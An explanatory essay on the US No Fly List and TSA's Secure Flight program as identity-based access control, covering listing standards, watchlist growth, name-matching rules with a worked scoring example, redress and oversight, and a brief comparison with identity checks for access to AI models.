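# No-Fly Lists and Secure Flight as Identity-Based Access Control, and What an Identity Check for AI Models Would Inherit

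## What is the No Fly List, and what does it mean to control access by identity?

The No Fly List is a secret US government list of people who may not board a commercial flight to, from, within or over the United States. It is a small part of the terrorist watchlist that the government set up after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist* (2024) cites media reports that the watchlist held roughly 2 million people at the end of 2023. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the agency responsible for airport security, checks every passenger against the No Fly List before an airline may issue a boarding pass.

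Salah Ali Ahmed, a US citizen who worked as an electrical technician in Georgia, was apparently kept off a flight by the No Fly List. According to the *Third Amended Complaint* (2013), which the American Civil Liberties Union and other lawyers filed for him and twelve other travellers, he went to Atlanta's airport on 16 July 2010 to fly to Yemen to visit relatives. An airline employee told him that his passport was "flagged" and that he could not board any flight. A TSA officer told him much the same and added that he could travel by car. Nobody gave him a reason. When he applied to the government for redress, he got a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that he was on a list. The government conceded that he was refused boarding and sent this letter, but only for the purposes of the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon's ruling in *Latif et al v. United States Department of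 Justice et al* (2014).

### Dangerous objects and dangerous people

Nothing in the record suggests that anyone objected to what Ahmed was carrying. Airports screen for both dangerous objects and dangerous people, and the two checks work differently. If an officer finds a knife with an X-ray machine, the passenger can see it too, can usually give it up and still catch the flight, and starts afresh on the next trip. An officer screening for dangerous people relies on someone else's earlier judgment about what a passenger might do, based on information the passenger has probably never seen. The passenger can't resolve the problem by handing something over, and the judgment applies at every airport. The U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon called placement on the No Fly List a "complete and indefinite ban" on boarding commercial flights.

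The case for screening people anyway is that a search can miss a weapon, and some dangerous passengers carry none. The No Fly List criteria cover not only hijackers and bombers but also people who might attack a US government facility abroad, according to *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Someone like that may be flying only to get there, in which case even a perfect bag search would find nothing.

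An identity gate is a control that grants or refuses access based on who a person is rather than what they carry or do at that moment.

### The five parts of an identity gate

Any identity gate, whether at an airport or a nightclub with a guest list, has five parts: proof of identity, a list, a matching rule, a decision, and a way to correct errors. At the nightclub, correcting an error may just mean disputing it with the doorman.

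An air passenger's identity check begins at booking. The airline asks for a full name, date of birth and gender, and sends them to TSA about 72 hours before the flight, or as soon as it can for a later booking, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Databases and the No Fly List*. These details are only the passenger's claim until a document at the airport confirms them. Someone who travels on a borrowed or forged identity defeats the identity check at this point, because all later checks are then done on the wrong person.

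The list is the set of records with which officials compare that identity. The watchlist contains names, birth dates and biometric data such as fingerprints, photographs and iris scans. It does not contain the reasons for listing anyone, which for international terrorism are kept in a separate classified database. The watchlist itself is sensitive but unclassified, so the government can share it with many agencies, including local police. But because it omits the reasons, an official who applies the list cannot tell from it whether a given person belongs there.

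A matching rule sets how similar two sets of details must be to count as the same person. Suppose Jon Petersen, born on 4 March 1970, is on the list, and John Pedersen, born on 4 April 1970, books a flight. They may be two people, or one person whose details were mistyped. If the rule accepts only exact matches, it can miss a listed man because his name was misspelled or transliterated differently from another alphabet. If it accepts near matches, it will catch him but also flag a number of strangers. GAO's *Terrorist Watch List Screening* (2006) describes how agencies want few missed matches without an unacceptable number of false ones. For a fixed set of details, a looser rule misses fewer matches but produces more false ones. Collecting another detail, such as a birth date, can reduce both kinds of error, provided that the detail is accurate on the list and in the booking.

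Someone then has to decide what happens after a match. Secure Flight, the TSA program that compares passengers with the watchlists, has three possible results: the passenger is cleared to fly, must go through extra screening first, or is barred from boarding. A match therefore need not mean refusal, and whoever designs an identity check can choose how severe the consequence is.

A process for correcting errors matters more for an identity check than for a bag search. A mistaken search is over in ten minutes, but a mistaken match recurs on every trip until somebody changes a record, because the name, the list and the matching rule stay the same. Air travellers can request that change through the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP).

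### Lists of the refused, the searched and the pre-approved

An identity gate can use a list of people to keep out, people to check more closely, or people to let through with fewer checks. US aviation uses all three kinds. The table draws on GAO's account of the criteria and their effects. In the table, "reasonable suspicion" is the government's basic standard for putting someone on the watchlist as a known or suspected terrorist.

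| List | Who is on it | What it means for the traveller |
|---|---|---|
| No Fly List | People who meet the reasonable-suspicion standard and a further test of the threat they pose | No boarding |
| Selectee List | People who meet the reasonable-suspicion standard and other criteria, which are secret | Extra screening at the airport, and possibly an air marshal on the flight |
| Expanded Selectee List | People who meet the reasonable-suspicion standard but not the Selectee criteria | Possibly the same treatment as for the Selectee List |
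| TSA PreCheck and Global Entry | Volunteers whom the government has vetted and approved as low-risk | Quicker airport screening (PreCheck) or quicker inspection on arrival in the United States (Global Entry) |

Pre-approved lists such as PreCheck reverse the default. Everyone may fly unless they are on the No Fly List, but people get PreCheck only if they apply and are approved. The same clerical error therefore has very different consequences. Someone TSA wrongly leaves out of PreCheck waits in the ordinary queue with most other passengers, while someone wrongly put on the No Fly List cannot fly and may be stuck at home or abroad. The U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon made a similar distinction when government lawyers relied on older cases, one about having to show photo identification and another about extra screening after a mistaken match. It found those burdens far lighter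 than a ban.

The lists are connected, though. The background check for PreCheck applicants includes the watchlist, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Screening Database and Preventing Terrorist Travel*. The watchlist also has a category called Watchlist Exceptions, for people who do not meet the reasonable-suspicion standard but have some connection to known or suspected terrorists. According to GAO, US citizens in that category may miss out on low-risk screening because of these connections, even though the evidence is too weak to put them on the No Fly List.

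PreCheck members know that they are members, but the government generally neither confirms nor denies that someone is on the watchlist. It argues that a suspect who learns he is listed might change his behaviour, destroy evidence or work out how investigators found him. That argument is serious for someone who doesn't know he is under active investigation, but it seems weaker for someone who has just been kept off a plane. In 2009 TSA told travellers who wondered about their status, on a page headed *Security Programs*, that anyone who obtained a boarding pass was not on the No Fly List, so the practical way to find out was to buy a ticket and try. Today US citizens and lawful permanent residents who have been kept off a flight by the No Fly List may learn of that status through DHS TRIP.

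### Who does what

Different agencies run different parts of this system. It begins with a nomination, an agency's proposal to add a person to the watchlist. Intelligence and federal law enforcement agencies make nominations, typically after someone finds a name in case files or raw intelligence. If the suspicion concerns international terrorism, the name goes to the National Counterterrorism Center, which keeps a classified database of the reasons for suspicion and passes eligible names on. The FBI alone handles purely domestic cases.

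Both routes lead to the Threat Screening Center, which the FBI administers. The government created it in 2003 as the Terrorist Screening Center, and the FBI renamed it in March 2025. Its staff accept or reject each nomination, and GAO describes the center as the final arbiter. The center maintains the watchlist and sends each screening agency the parts that agency needs.

TSA receives the No Fly, Selectee and Expanded Selectee lists but does not choose the names on them. It runs Secure Flight, which compares passengers with the lists. Airlines did this themselves before Secure Flight took over. Now they collect passengers' details, send them to TSA, and issue or withhold boarding passes based on TSA's response. If a passenger arrives at the airport without TSA clearance, the airline can send updated details or call Secure Flight, whose staff may contact the Screening Center to confirm or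 rule out the match.

Complaints go back along the same chain. TSA administers DHS TRIP, and its *DHS Traveler Redress Inquiry Program* page invites applications from people who cannot print a boarding pass, are delayed or turned away, or repeatedly face extra screening. If an applicant exactly or nearly matches someone on the watchlist, DHS TRIP forwards the file to the Screening Center, which consults the agency that nominated that person. Travellers cannot apply directly to the Screening Center. The ACLU objected in 2013 that they had to plead with an office that lacked the power to help them.

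Because the work is divided this way, those closer to the passenger know less about the case. The nominating agency knows why it proposed a name, the Screening Center knows that the nomination passed, and TSA has identifying details and a category. The airline employee at the counter in Atlanta had only the word "flagged", and may have been willing to explain but had no further information to give.

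### Misidentification and wrongful listing

A gate like this can stop the wrong person in two ways. Misidentification is mistaking someone who is not listed for someone who is. Wrongful listing is putting someone on the list who should not be there, so that even a correct match stops the wrong person.

GAO drew this distinction in 2006 and divided wrongly listed people into those who never belonged on the watchlist and those who once did but no longer do. Its 2025 report describes how wrongful listing can happen. The damaging information about a person may turn out to be false, or their circumstances may change, for instance when they cut ties with a suspected terrorist. An official may also enter an innocent traveller's details in a suspect's record. That looks like a misidentification to the traveller, but the error is in the list, and more careful matching won't catch it because the innocent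 person's details are now part of the record.

Misidentification and wrongful listing need different remedies. A misidentified traveller was never on the watchlist and so cannot be removed from it, but officials can record that this John Pedersen is not the listed Jon Petersen. TSA does this by adding the traveller to its Cleared List, and the traveller then enters a redress control number when booking. More identifying data generally helps to prevent such mistakes. To correct a wrongful listing, someone has to reconsider the reasons for it, which means involving the nominating agency and, usually, secret evidence. More identifying data does not help here, because a fingerprint would only confirm that the traveller is the person listed.

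Official documents sometimes fail to distinguish the two. GAO's 2025 report counts the groups separately, but one passage uses "misidentified" for people who stayed on the watchlist too long. A traveller at the airport is also unlikely to be able to tell them apart. Extra screening may not even involve the watchlist, because TSA also picks passengers at random. When the court ruled in June 2014, the public record did not show whether the government had confused Ahmed with someone else, had listed him wrongly, or had listed him on grounds that met its own criteria. He could not argue his case effectively without knowing which of these had happened.

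### Due process

Whether the government may leave someone in that position is a question of procedural due process. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the federal government from taking away life, liberty or property without due process of law. According to the Congressional Research Service, this typically means notice and a chance to be heard before a neutral party. To decide how much process a case requires, courts weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake, how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk, and the government's interest, which here includes keeping its sources secret.

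### Why the comparison with AI arises

Some AI companies now ask who a user is before they grant certain capabilities. In June 2026 the US government ordered the developer Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two of its models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, concluded that developers and their customers should consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. A company that builds such controls is building an identity gate and has to supply the same five parts.

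An AI company could check users' identities without building its own version of the No Fly List. A trusted access program, in which a company gives vetted users capabilities that it withholds from others, is more like PreCheck, in that people apply and those who fail still get the ordinary service. A rule about nationality needs no list of names, but it depends almost entirely on proof of identity, because a user's name and birth date do not establish citizenship.

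AI developers also have a counterpart to the bag search. Anthropic describes safeguards that limit misuse of its model for tasks such as cyberattacks, and such a safeguard can screen requests without regard to who makes them. Like a bag search, it misses some things, and Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently make its safeguards impossible to bypass. It can also block legitimate work, since a security researcher and a criminal may make the same request. Knowing who is asking is one way to tell them apart, if the identity check is correct.

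## Who is put on the list, and how did it grow?

A No Fly listing begins with a nomination and requires neither a court order nor a criminal charge. The Congressional Research Service explains that a nomination can be any proposed change to a watchlist record, including deleting it or moving it to a less serious category, so the same procedure adds people to the list and removes them.

### From a tip to a boarding ban

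Suppose a father tells a U.S. embassy that his son has joined an extremist group abroad. Analysts at the National Counterterrorism Center can record the son in their classified database, the Terrorist Identities Datamart Environment (TIDE), but that doesn't by itself put him on the watchlist. In October 2020, TIDE held about 2.5 million identities, fewer than 1% of them U.S. citizens or lawful permanent residents.

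These analysts, or the FBI in a purely domestic case, send nominations to the Screening Center. Staff there check that each record contains enough personal details for a screener to tell whether a traveller is the person listed, and that it rests on enough "derogatory information", the government's term for the evidence against someone. The Intercept's *March 2013 Watchlisting Guidance* (2013), the text of a leaked government rulebook, has a separate chapter on each requirement. Staff at any stage should reject a nomination that fails either one.

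Someone who meets the standard for the watchlist is not necessarily on the No Fly List. Names in the default category, Other Known or Suspected Terrorists, go to every agency that screens people. As an example of the category's effects, GAO cites immigration trouble for lawful permanent residents, not a flying ban. Only the names of people who also meet the No Fly or Selectee criteria go to TSA for those lists.

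Once someone is listed, the listing has to be checked to make sure it still makes sense. The Center reviews its records for quality and has a twice-yearly review of U.S. persons. But in March 2025 GAO recommended that the Center start monitoring whether it meets its own time frames for that review. It also recommended that the National Counterterrorism Center create a process for reviewing its nominations of U.S. persons every year, and set time frames for removing or correcting those people's TIDE records. These basic controls were still missing two decades after the watchlist began. The agencies that commented accepted the recommendations directed to them, but by August 2025 they had carried out only one of GAO's 24.

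Removal follows the same route as listing. If an FBI investigation finds no link to terrorism, for example, the FBI should close the case and ask the Center to remove the person. In practice, this depends on someone reviewing the file. National security officials told CBS News that some people on the watchlist should probably be removed, but that the Center lacked the staff to audit every file regularly, according to Axios' *About 2 million people now on U.S. terrorism watchlist* (2023).

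### How much evidence a listing takes

The basic standard for listing someone is reasonable suspicion. The government must know or reasonably suspect that the person is engaging in, has engaged in, or intends to engage in terrorism, preparation for it, or anything that aids or furthers it. A person can therefore be listed for something they have not yet done, or for helping somebody else.

American lawyers know the phrase "reasonable suspicion" from street policing. An officer who can point to specific grounds for suspicion, rather than a hunch, may briefly stop and question someone. An arrest requires probable cause, meaning facts that make it fairly likely the person committed a crime, and a conviction requires proof of a particular crime beyond reasonable doubt. The watchlist uses the lowest of these standards. The Intercept's *Watch Commander* (2014) noted that the leaked guidelines do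 not require "concrete facts" or "irrefutable evidence".

A listing also lasts longer than a street stop, which usually ends within minutes, because it continues until an official ends it. A judge approves an arrest warrant, and a trial has a judge and often a jury, but executive branch officials alone decide whom to watchlist, normally without that person's knowledge. Someone can stay on the list after an acquittal, since a jury can doubt that they are guilty while an official still reasonably suspects it.

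A low standard also means that a list can contain many harmless people even when officials follow the rules. Courts do not put a percentage on reasonable suspicion, but it can be met when the probability is well below 50 percent. Suppose officials have 1,000 files, each suggesting a one-in-five chance that the person is involved in terrorism, and they list everyone. About 800 of those people are harmless, but an auditor who checked only whether each file met the standard would find no errors.

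To be put on the No Fly List, a person must also meet at least one of two criteria. They must either pose a threat of committing an act of terrorism against an aircraft, the US homeland, or a US government facility abroad and its staff, or pose a threat of committing a violent act of terrorism anywhere and be capable of doing so. These criteria narrow the kind of threat that counts but, as GAO reports them, do not require stronger evidence than the rest of the watchlist does.

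The Watchlist Exceptions category is for people who fall below the standard. According to a 2023 Senate committee report covered by The Washington Times (2023), these "exception records" included people associated with international crime and people the military had detained. The committee also found that the watchlist included relatives of terrorists and people whom officials had suspected but never determined to be terrorists. Exception records do not put anyone on the No Fly List, but they help explain why the watchlist is so much larger than the number of people anyone thinks might attack a plane.

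### How many people are listed

Before September 2001, US aviation authorities had barred fewer than twenty people from flying. According to press reports, the No Fly List nearly tripled in two years, from 16,000 people in 2011 to 21,000 in 2012 and 47,000 in 2013.

The whole watchlist is much larger than the no-fly list, but people sometimes quote its size as the number of people who cannot fly. In the table below, the figures for 2003 to 2023 come from CBS News (2023), and the 2024 figure comes from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes. The Board counted about 6,000 Americans among the 1.1 million people listed, or roughly one in 180.

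| Date | No Fly List | Whole watchlist |
|---|---|---|
| Before September 2001 | Fewer than 20 | Did not yet exist |
| December 2003 | – | About 120,000 |
| 2011 | 16,000 | – |
| 2012 | 21,000 | – |
| 2013 | 47,000 | – |
| 2017 | – | 1.16 million |
| End of 2023 | – | About 2 million |
| August 2024 | – | About 1.1 million |

The last two figures are hard to reconcile. The Center may have removed hundreds of thousands of people in eight months. That is plausible, because the FBI told CBS News that it now required more identifying information for a listing and would remove older entries that didn't have enough. Alternatively, the two counts may have measured different things. The Senate committee counted at least 1.8 million *records* in 2023, and a person with several aliases can have several records. Both explanations may be true, but outsiders can't easily check because the Center does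 not publish the size of the watchlist.

### Why the lists grew

Part of the early growth came from combining existing lists. Before 2003, federal agencies kept many separate watchlists and did not necessarily share or compare them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Screening Database*. The new Screening Center merged these lists. It had a consolidated list by 2004 but issued no official guidance on whom to put on it until July 2007, according to Kahan (2017) in the *Harvard National Security Journal*.

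The watchlist grew nearly tenfold between 2003 and 2017. Combining old lists doesn't explain that growth, or how the No Fly List changed after 2009. On 25 December 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit with explosives hidden in his underwear, but the bomb malfunctioned and passengers and crew overpowered him. His father had warned the US embassy in Nigeria about him the month before. His name was in TIDE, but the warning alone did not meet the standard for the watchlist, and nobody connected it with other intelligence that pointed to him. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist Nominations and Screening Processes* summarizes what different parts of the government already held on him.

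The system had received the tip and then filtered it out. The government responded by loosening the filter. It issued new watchlisting guidance in 2010, and press accounts from the next two years describe two important changes. Officials could now list someone based on a single tip if they found it credible, and the No Fly List extended to people who threatened targets other than aircraft. The jump from 16,000 to 47,000 names came soon afterwards. Looser rules would be expected to add names, but the timing doesn't prove that they caused the whole increase, since the number of people agencies had reason to worry about may have grown too.

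Individual officials also have an incentive to add names and keep them on the list. An analyst who leaves out a man who then bombs an airliner can expect an inquiry, congressional hearings and perhaps the end of a career. An analyst who lists a harmless man will probably never hear about it, because the man usually can't find out that he is listed, and he alone suffers the consequences. Taking a name off is riskier still, because it leaves a record of who made the decision. Omar Mateen, who killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016, had reportedly been on the watchlist during an FBI investigation that was closed before the attack. Even if the agents followed the removal rules exactly, an official who remembers that case will be slower to approve the next removal.

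### Is a low threshold justified?

Defenders of the low threshold treat a listing as a reason to investigate. Russ Travers, a longtime intelligence official who helped create the watchlist, told CBS News that being on it doesn't make someone a terrorist, but means that an agency has found something that calls for "a closer look." Information about plots tends to arrive in fragments, and an attack may happen before officials have probable cause. Before the 2009 attempt, a stricter reading of the evidence kept Abdulmutallab off the watchlist. A mistaken listing may also do little harm to many people, since the vast majority of those listed are foreigners with no known connection to the United States, and some may never try to go there.

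Critics doubt that such a list is fair or useful. Just Security's *Oversight Board’s Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*, whose writers had already criticised the watchlists for the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, argues that officials can nominate anyone they think *might* meet the criteria, even if the person probably does not. Officials may not list people solely because of race, ethnicity, religion or national origin, but they may consider these, so a nomination could rest almost entirely on someone's religion as long as it included one other factor. The article also cites the Council on American-Islamic Relations, a Muslim civil rights group, which analysed leaked watchlist data and found that almost all the names were Muslim. It also argues that the government has never shown publicly that the watchlists make the country safer.

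The "closer look" argument is convincing for extra screening. If a weak tip leads to ten extra minutes at a checkpoint, a one-in-five chance that the traveller is dangerous seems more than enough. The argument is much less convincing for the No Fly List, which bars the traveller from boarding instead of having him searched and letting him board if he is carrying nothing. An obvious compromise would be to keep reasonable suspicion for extra screening and require stronger evidence for a ban.

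That compromise is riskier than a ban, though, because a search can miss a bomb. On the father's warning alone, Abdulmutallab might have ended up on the Selectee List, and a search would have had to find explosives sewn into his underwear, which a metal detector would not have found. How much the ban adds therefore depends partly on how good the search is. The government's case was stronger in 2009 than it would be at an airport whose scanners and officers reliably find such a device.

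### What the Oversight Board found

The Oversight Board released a report on the watchlist on 23 January 2025. According to Just Security, its main finding about data quality is that the government prioritizes acquiring new information over reviewing old information that may no longer be accurate. One would expect this from the incentives. A list run this way will grow by default, because adding names takes priority over removing them.

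The Board recommended that the Screening Center regularly review the watchlist under fixed procedures and remove people who no longer belong on it. It wanted the Watchlisting Advisory Council, the interagency body that sets the standards, to write those procedures. For Americans, it urged a more active review of both the reliability of the evidence against them and anything in their favour. The government had long said that it reviewed Americans' records every year. These recommendations, and GAO's two months later, suggest that the reviews were less thorough or less consistent than that statement implied.

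Watchlist records can now include evidence in a person's favour, which the Board calls "substantive mitigating information". Reviewers can weigh only what is in the file. If it says that a man travelled to a region where militants train, but not that he went there to bury his mother, even a careful reviewer will approve the listing. In 2023 the agencies also introduced a new type of identifying detail, which they applied to the entire watchlist in 2024. The Board asked them to assess whether either change had made the records more accurate or misidentification less likely. It could not publish what the new detail was because the agencies objected, though they had allowed it to publish similar information before.

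The Board also reported that, of 268 Americans on the watchlist who filed complaints in 2022 and 2023, roughly a third were removed. The error rate for the whole list can't be inferred from this, because people who complain may have better cases than people who don't, and some may have been removed because their circumstances had changed. But a third is high for records that officials had supposedly been reviewing every year, and officials took a fresh look only after a complaint.

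Just Security faults the Board for not trying to measure whether the watchlist works and for not investigating complaints of bias against Muslim travellers. The Terrorist Screening Center's *Overview of Watchlisting System* (2018), a government document filed in court, lists the Board among the outside bodies that regularly evaluate watchlisting. The Board is unlikely to take up either question soon. Within days of the January 2025 report, President Trump dismissed all of its Democratic members. By April 2026 it had a single member, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

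### Cartels and gangs since 2025

The biggest recent change is in who counts as a terrorist. In February 2025 the Trump administration designated eight drug cartels and gangs as foreign terrorist organisations, among them the Sinaloa cartel, MS-13 and Tren de Aragua. The following month the FBI renamed the Screening Center. According to its announcement in Punjab Outlook's *The Terrorist Screening Center Changes Name to the Threat Screening Center*, the word "Threat" reflected a mission that had grown beyond terrorism to include transnational organised crime. The FBI expected the designations to give the Center much more information about such criminals.

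The Financial Express' *FBI looks to add drug cartel suspects to terror watch list* reports that an FBI document told agencies to share what they held on members of the newly designated groups, "including their family members and associates", with the National Counterterrorism Center. The Screening Center would then lead in deciding which names to add to the watchlist. Agencies therefore had to share what they held on a gang member's sister, but whether she is added depends on how the Screening Center applies the reasonable-suspicion standard and its exceptions.

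The administration designated 25 groups in 2025, more than any previous administration had in four years, according to The Washington Times (2025). Israel National News' *Trump expanding foreign terror organization list* (2026) reported that it added another Guatemalan criminal organisation in November 2026. Each designation increases the number of people officials can suspect of terrorism, even though the wording of the standard stays the same.

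The effect already shows in border statistics. Giaritelli (2026), in *12,000 suspected terrorists anticipated at US border in 2026*, reports that US border officers were on course to encounter 12,292 known or suspected terrorists that year, about 16 times as many as before, and attributes the increase to the cartel designations. Comparisons with earlier years should account for the changed definition. The figure is also a poor guide to the No Fly List, because a cartel member must still meet the further test of posing a threat of terrorism, and a smuggler who has never planned an attack might not. But if the government treats a cartel's ordinary violence as terrorism, many more of its members could qualify.

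It is less clear whether the Center's work has also expanded to Americans suspected of domestic extremism. The journalist Ken Klippenstein, citing an unnamed intelligence official, reports in *Secretive Watchlisting Center Executing NSPM-7* that the Center is helping to carry out a 2025 presidential memorandum on domestic terrorism. The article also dates the Center's change of name to 2021, four years earlier than GAO does, so its other claims should be treated with caution. Klippenstein (2026), in *ICE Expands Watchlist Effort*, offers firmer evidence of a different development. He cites a contractor's job advertisement for an analyst to support Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The analyst's duties include nominating people for a watchlist and refer to "criminal actors and networks", but the advertisement does not specify which watchlist. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's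 parent department, denies that it runs a database of domestic terrorists.

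## How does Secure Flight decide who may board?

Until 2009, each airline decided whether a passenger's name was close enough to one on the No Fly List to count as a match. Airlines had checked names against government lists since the early 1990s, and TSA kept them in that role after the 2001 attacks. TSA posted new lists on a secure website, usually every day. Airlines downloaded the lists and checked their passengers against them in the 24 hours before departure, either with software or by hand.

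### Why the government took over

TSA told airlines to look for names identical or similar to those on the lists, but until April 2008 it did not specify which variations to check. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2008) draws on interviews with 14 airlines that carried about 70% of domestic passengers. Some compared more variations than others, and not all of them looked for similar names. If John Robert Smith was on the No Fly List and booked as J.R. Smith, an airline that looked only for identical names would let him board, while another might stop him.

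Airlines also had a commercial reason not to match names carefully, since doing so could lengthen queues while the security benefit went mostly to other people. Ten of the 14 told GAO that comparing similar names flagged more passengers, and 12 said that large numbers of flagged passengers could cause congestion at ticket counters, where staff had to check each one's identification.

Between 2005 and 2007, TSA recorded several cases in which people on the No Fly List boarded international flights because an airline had failed to match them to the list. Customs officials discovered most of these failures when they ran their own check after the airline's. Some planes had to divert. Domestic flights had no second check, so nobody could tell how many listed people flew on them. TSA's routine inspections were unlikely to reveal the problem either. In fiscal year 2007, inspectors found airlines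 in compliance in 99% of 1,145 inspections, but the records of only 61 inspections mentioned testing name matching.

TSA's first plan for a replacement would have done much more than match names. Airlines already ran CAPPS, a system that picked passengers for extra screening based on their reservations and itineraries. In March 2003 TSA began work on CAPPS II, which would have classified passengers by risk using further data, including commercial databases. It could therefore have rated a passenger high-risk even if no agency had nominated him for a watchlist. TSA stopped work on CAPPS II in August 2004 because of development problems and privacy concerns.

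The month before, the 9/11 Commission had recommended that TSA take over list matching from the airlines and use the government's larger set of watchlists. Congress required the takeover in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004. TSA gave its next program, Secure Flight, the narrower job of comparing passengers with a list, and the version it eventually put into operation did not use commercial data. Even so, the program took more than four years to launch, including a suspension in 2006 to reassess it. TSA issued the final regulation, *Secure Flight Program*, in October 2008.

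Congress had also set ten conditions for the program, covering matters such as redress, false matches and privacy. The Department of Homeland Security certified in September 2008 that it had met all ten. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2009), GAO told congressional staff on 7 January 2009 that the department had generally not met five of them. TSA still took over matching for the first flights on 30 January, according to its *Keeping bad people off planes* (2024). By April, GAO considered nine conditions met and the tenth, on costs and schedules, partly met. Secure Flight covered all the airlines subject to the rule by November 2010.

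### From booking to boarding pass

Under the 2008 rule, a booking goes through these steps:

1. The airline collects the passenger's full name, date of birth and gender, which are compulsory. It must also ask for a Redress Number, which the government gives people who apply to DHS TRIP, or a Known Traveler Number, which identifies someone the government has already vetted as low-risk. Passengers don't have to give either number.
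2. About 72 hours before departure, the airline sends these details to TSA, along with the itinerary and any passport details it holds. It sends later bookings and changes as soon as it has them.
3. TSA's computers compare the passenger with the watchlists and with the Cleared List of previously misidentified travellers. If there is no match, the airline can issue a boarding pass.
4. If the details exactly or closely match a listed person's, TSA tells the airline to withhold the boarding pass. A TSA analyst then reviews the case, provided there is enough information, and may consult other government databases, including classified ones.
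5. If the analyst rules out the match, TSA releases the boarding pass. If the match still looks possible, the analyst asks the Screening Center to confirm it.
6. If neither can settle the question before the passenger checks in, the passenger must show identification to the airline at the airport. The airline sends the new details to TSA, and may have to phone in a physical description.

TSA originally proposed letting passengers choose whether to give their date of birth and gender. It made both compulsory in the final rule because they would greatly reduce the number of people mistaken for someone on the list, according to *Secure Flight Basics*, a TSA guide for travellers from the program's early years. For most passengers, the check ends by the third step. The same guide reports that TSA cleared more than 99% of passengers before they reached the airport.

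The airline gets one of three results and has to act on it. It does not make its own judgment about the match.

| Result from TSA | What the airline must do |
|---|---|
| Cleared | It may issue an ordinary boarding pass, though TSA can still pick the passenger for random extra screening |
| Selected for enhanced screening | It may issue a boarding pass, but must mark the passenger for extra screening |
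| Boarding pass withheld | It must not issue a boarding pass, and must ask for identification at the airport. It can issue one only if TSA then changes the result |

The third result may at first mean only that TSA has not yet ruled out a match to the No Fly List. In its proposed rule, TSA described a way to resolve possible matches to the No Fly List but not to the Selectee List. The final rule applies the same process to both lists, so someone with a name similar to a selectee's can also avoid extra screening. If TSA confirms a match, it may alert airport police or air marshals.

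The comparison normally covers only the parts of the watchlist meant for aviation. TSA may check passengers on a particular route against the whole watchlist, or against law enforcement and intelligence databases, if it thinks that route faces a greater threat. GAO's *Secure Flight* (2014) reports that the program at first identified high-risk passengers only by comparing them with the No Fly and Selectee Lists, but later began classifying passengers as high, low or unknown risk. These risk categories brought back part of what TSA had wanted from CAPPS II.

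### How close is close enough?

The automatic comparison in the third step scores how closely each passenger matches a watchlist record. GAO described three settings that TSA controls. TSA sets how much weight each detail gets, such as the name compared with the date of birth. It also decides which differences still count as a possible match, including which name variations and how wide a range of birth dates. Finally, it sets the score above which the system flags a passenger, so a threshold of 95 flags fewer people than one of 85.

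Name variations include initials, missing middle names, swapped first and middle names, and typing errors. Names from other alphabets are harder to match because they often have no single correct English spelling. One Russian first name can be written Aleksei, Aleksey, Alexei or Alexey. A man's name may be spelled differently in his passport, on his driving licence and in an intelligence report. Matching software can deal with this by listing known variants or by comparing how names sound, but TSA has not published its method.

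Choosing the range of birth dates is a policy decision as much as a technical one. Before Secure Flight launched, a contractor tested it with a simulated passenger list and watchlist, using a wider range of birth dates than TSA's to decide what counted as a match. The system missed some of these matches. TSA's intelligence officials concluded that the misses did not pose an unacceptable risk, and that a wider range would flag too many innocent people. GAO examined how the test was done, but did not assess whether TSA's definition of a match was appropriate.

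### One name, three checks

Suppose the No Fly List includes Aleksei Volkov, born on 12 June 1975. Two other men, both called Alexey Volkov, book flights. One is a dentist born on 3 November 1991, and the other is a teacher born on 12 April 1976. The men are invented, and so are the scoring rules here, because TSA keeps its real settings secret.

An exact comparison of names alone would clear both men because the spelling differs, but it would also clear the listed man if he booked as Alexey. A system that recognises variant spellings might score the names at 95 out of 100. With a threshold of 85, it would flag the dentist, the teacher and every other Alexey Volkov who flies, because it has no other information to tell them apart.

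The score can also include the date of birth. In this example, the name counts for 60% of the score and the date for 40%. The date scores 100 for an exact match and loses one point for each month of difference, down to zero. The dentist was born more than 16 years after the listed man, so his date scores zero and his total is 0.6 × 95 = 57. The system clears him. The teacher was born ten months after the listed man, so his date scores 90. His total is 57 + 0.4 × 90 = 93, and the system still flags him.

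An analyst may be able to use the teacher's passport details or other records to rule out the match. If not, the teacher can't print a boarding pass at home and must show his identification at the airport. Unless the result is added to his record, the same thing can happen on his next trip.

A Redress Number can stop this from recurring. Once officials have checked the teacher's documents and added him to the Cleared List, the number links his booking to that decision. His details still resemble the listed man's, but the system has a record that he is someone else. TSA explained that travellers get a number as soon as they apply, before anyone has reviewed the case, so having one does not show that officials have cleared its holder.

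| Details compared | Dentist, born 1991 | Teacher, born 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 95, flagged | 95, flagged |
| Name and date of birth | 57, cleared | 93, flagged |
| Name, date of birth and Redress Number | Cleared without needing one | Cleared, if he is on the Cleared List |

The date of birth rules out most false matches. Suppose 200 innocent men with this name fly in a month, and their birth dates are spread evenly over 50 years. Under these rules, the system flags only those born within about two and a half years of the listed man. That five-year span is a tenth of the total, so the system flags about 20 men instead of 200. Gender doesn't help here, because nearly everyone called Alexey is male. It helps more with names that both men and women use, or when a booking gives only initials.

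TSA could clear the teacher without a Redress Number by raising the threshold to 95. But suppose an official had entered the listed man's birth date on the watchlist with a ten-month error. If the listed man booked as Alexey with his true date of birth, he would also score 93, and the system would clear him too. The Redress Number is better because it clears one person without loosening the check for everyone else. But the teacher must first be stopped, work out why, and apply for one.

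### Proof of identity at the checkpoint

These calculations all depend on the details in the booking. If the listed man books as Peter Novak, born in 1980, Secure Flight will find no match, because Peter Novak is not on the list. GAO noted in 2009 that passengers might give false details to avoid detection, and that TSA was working on the problem.

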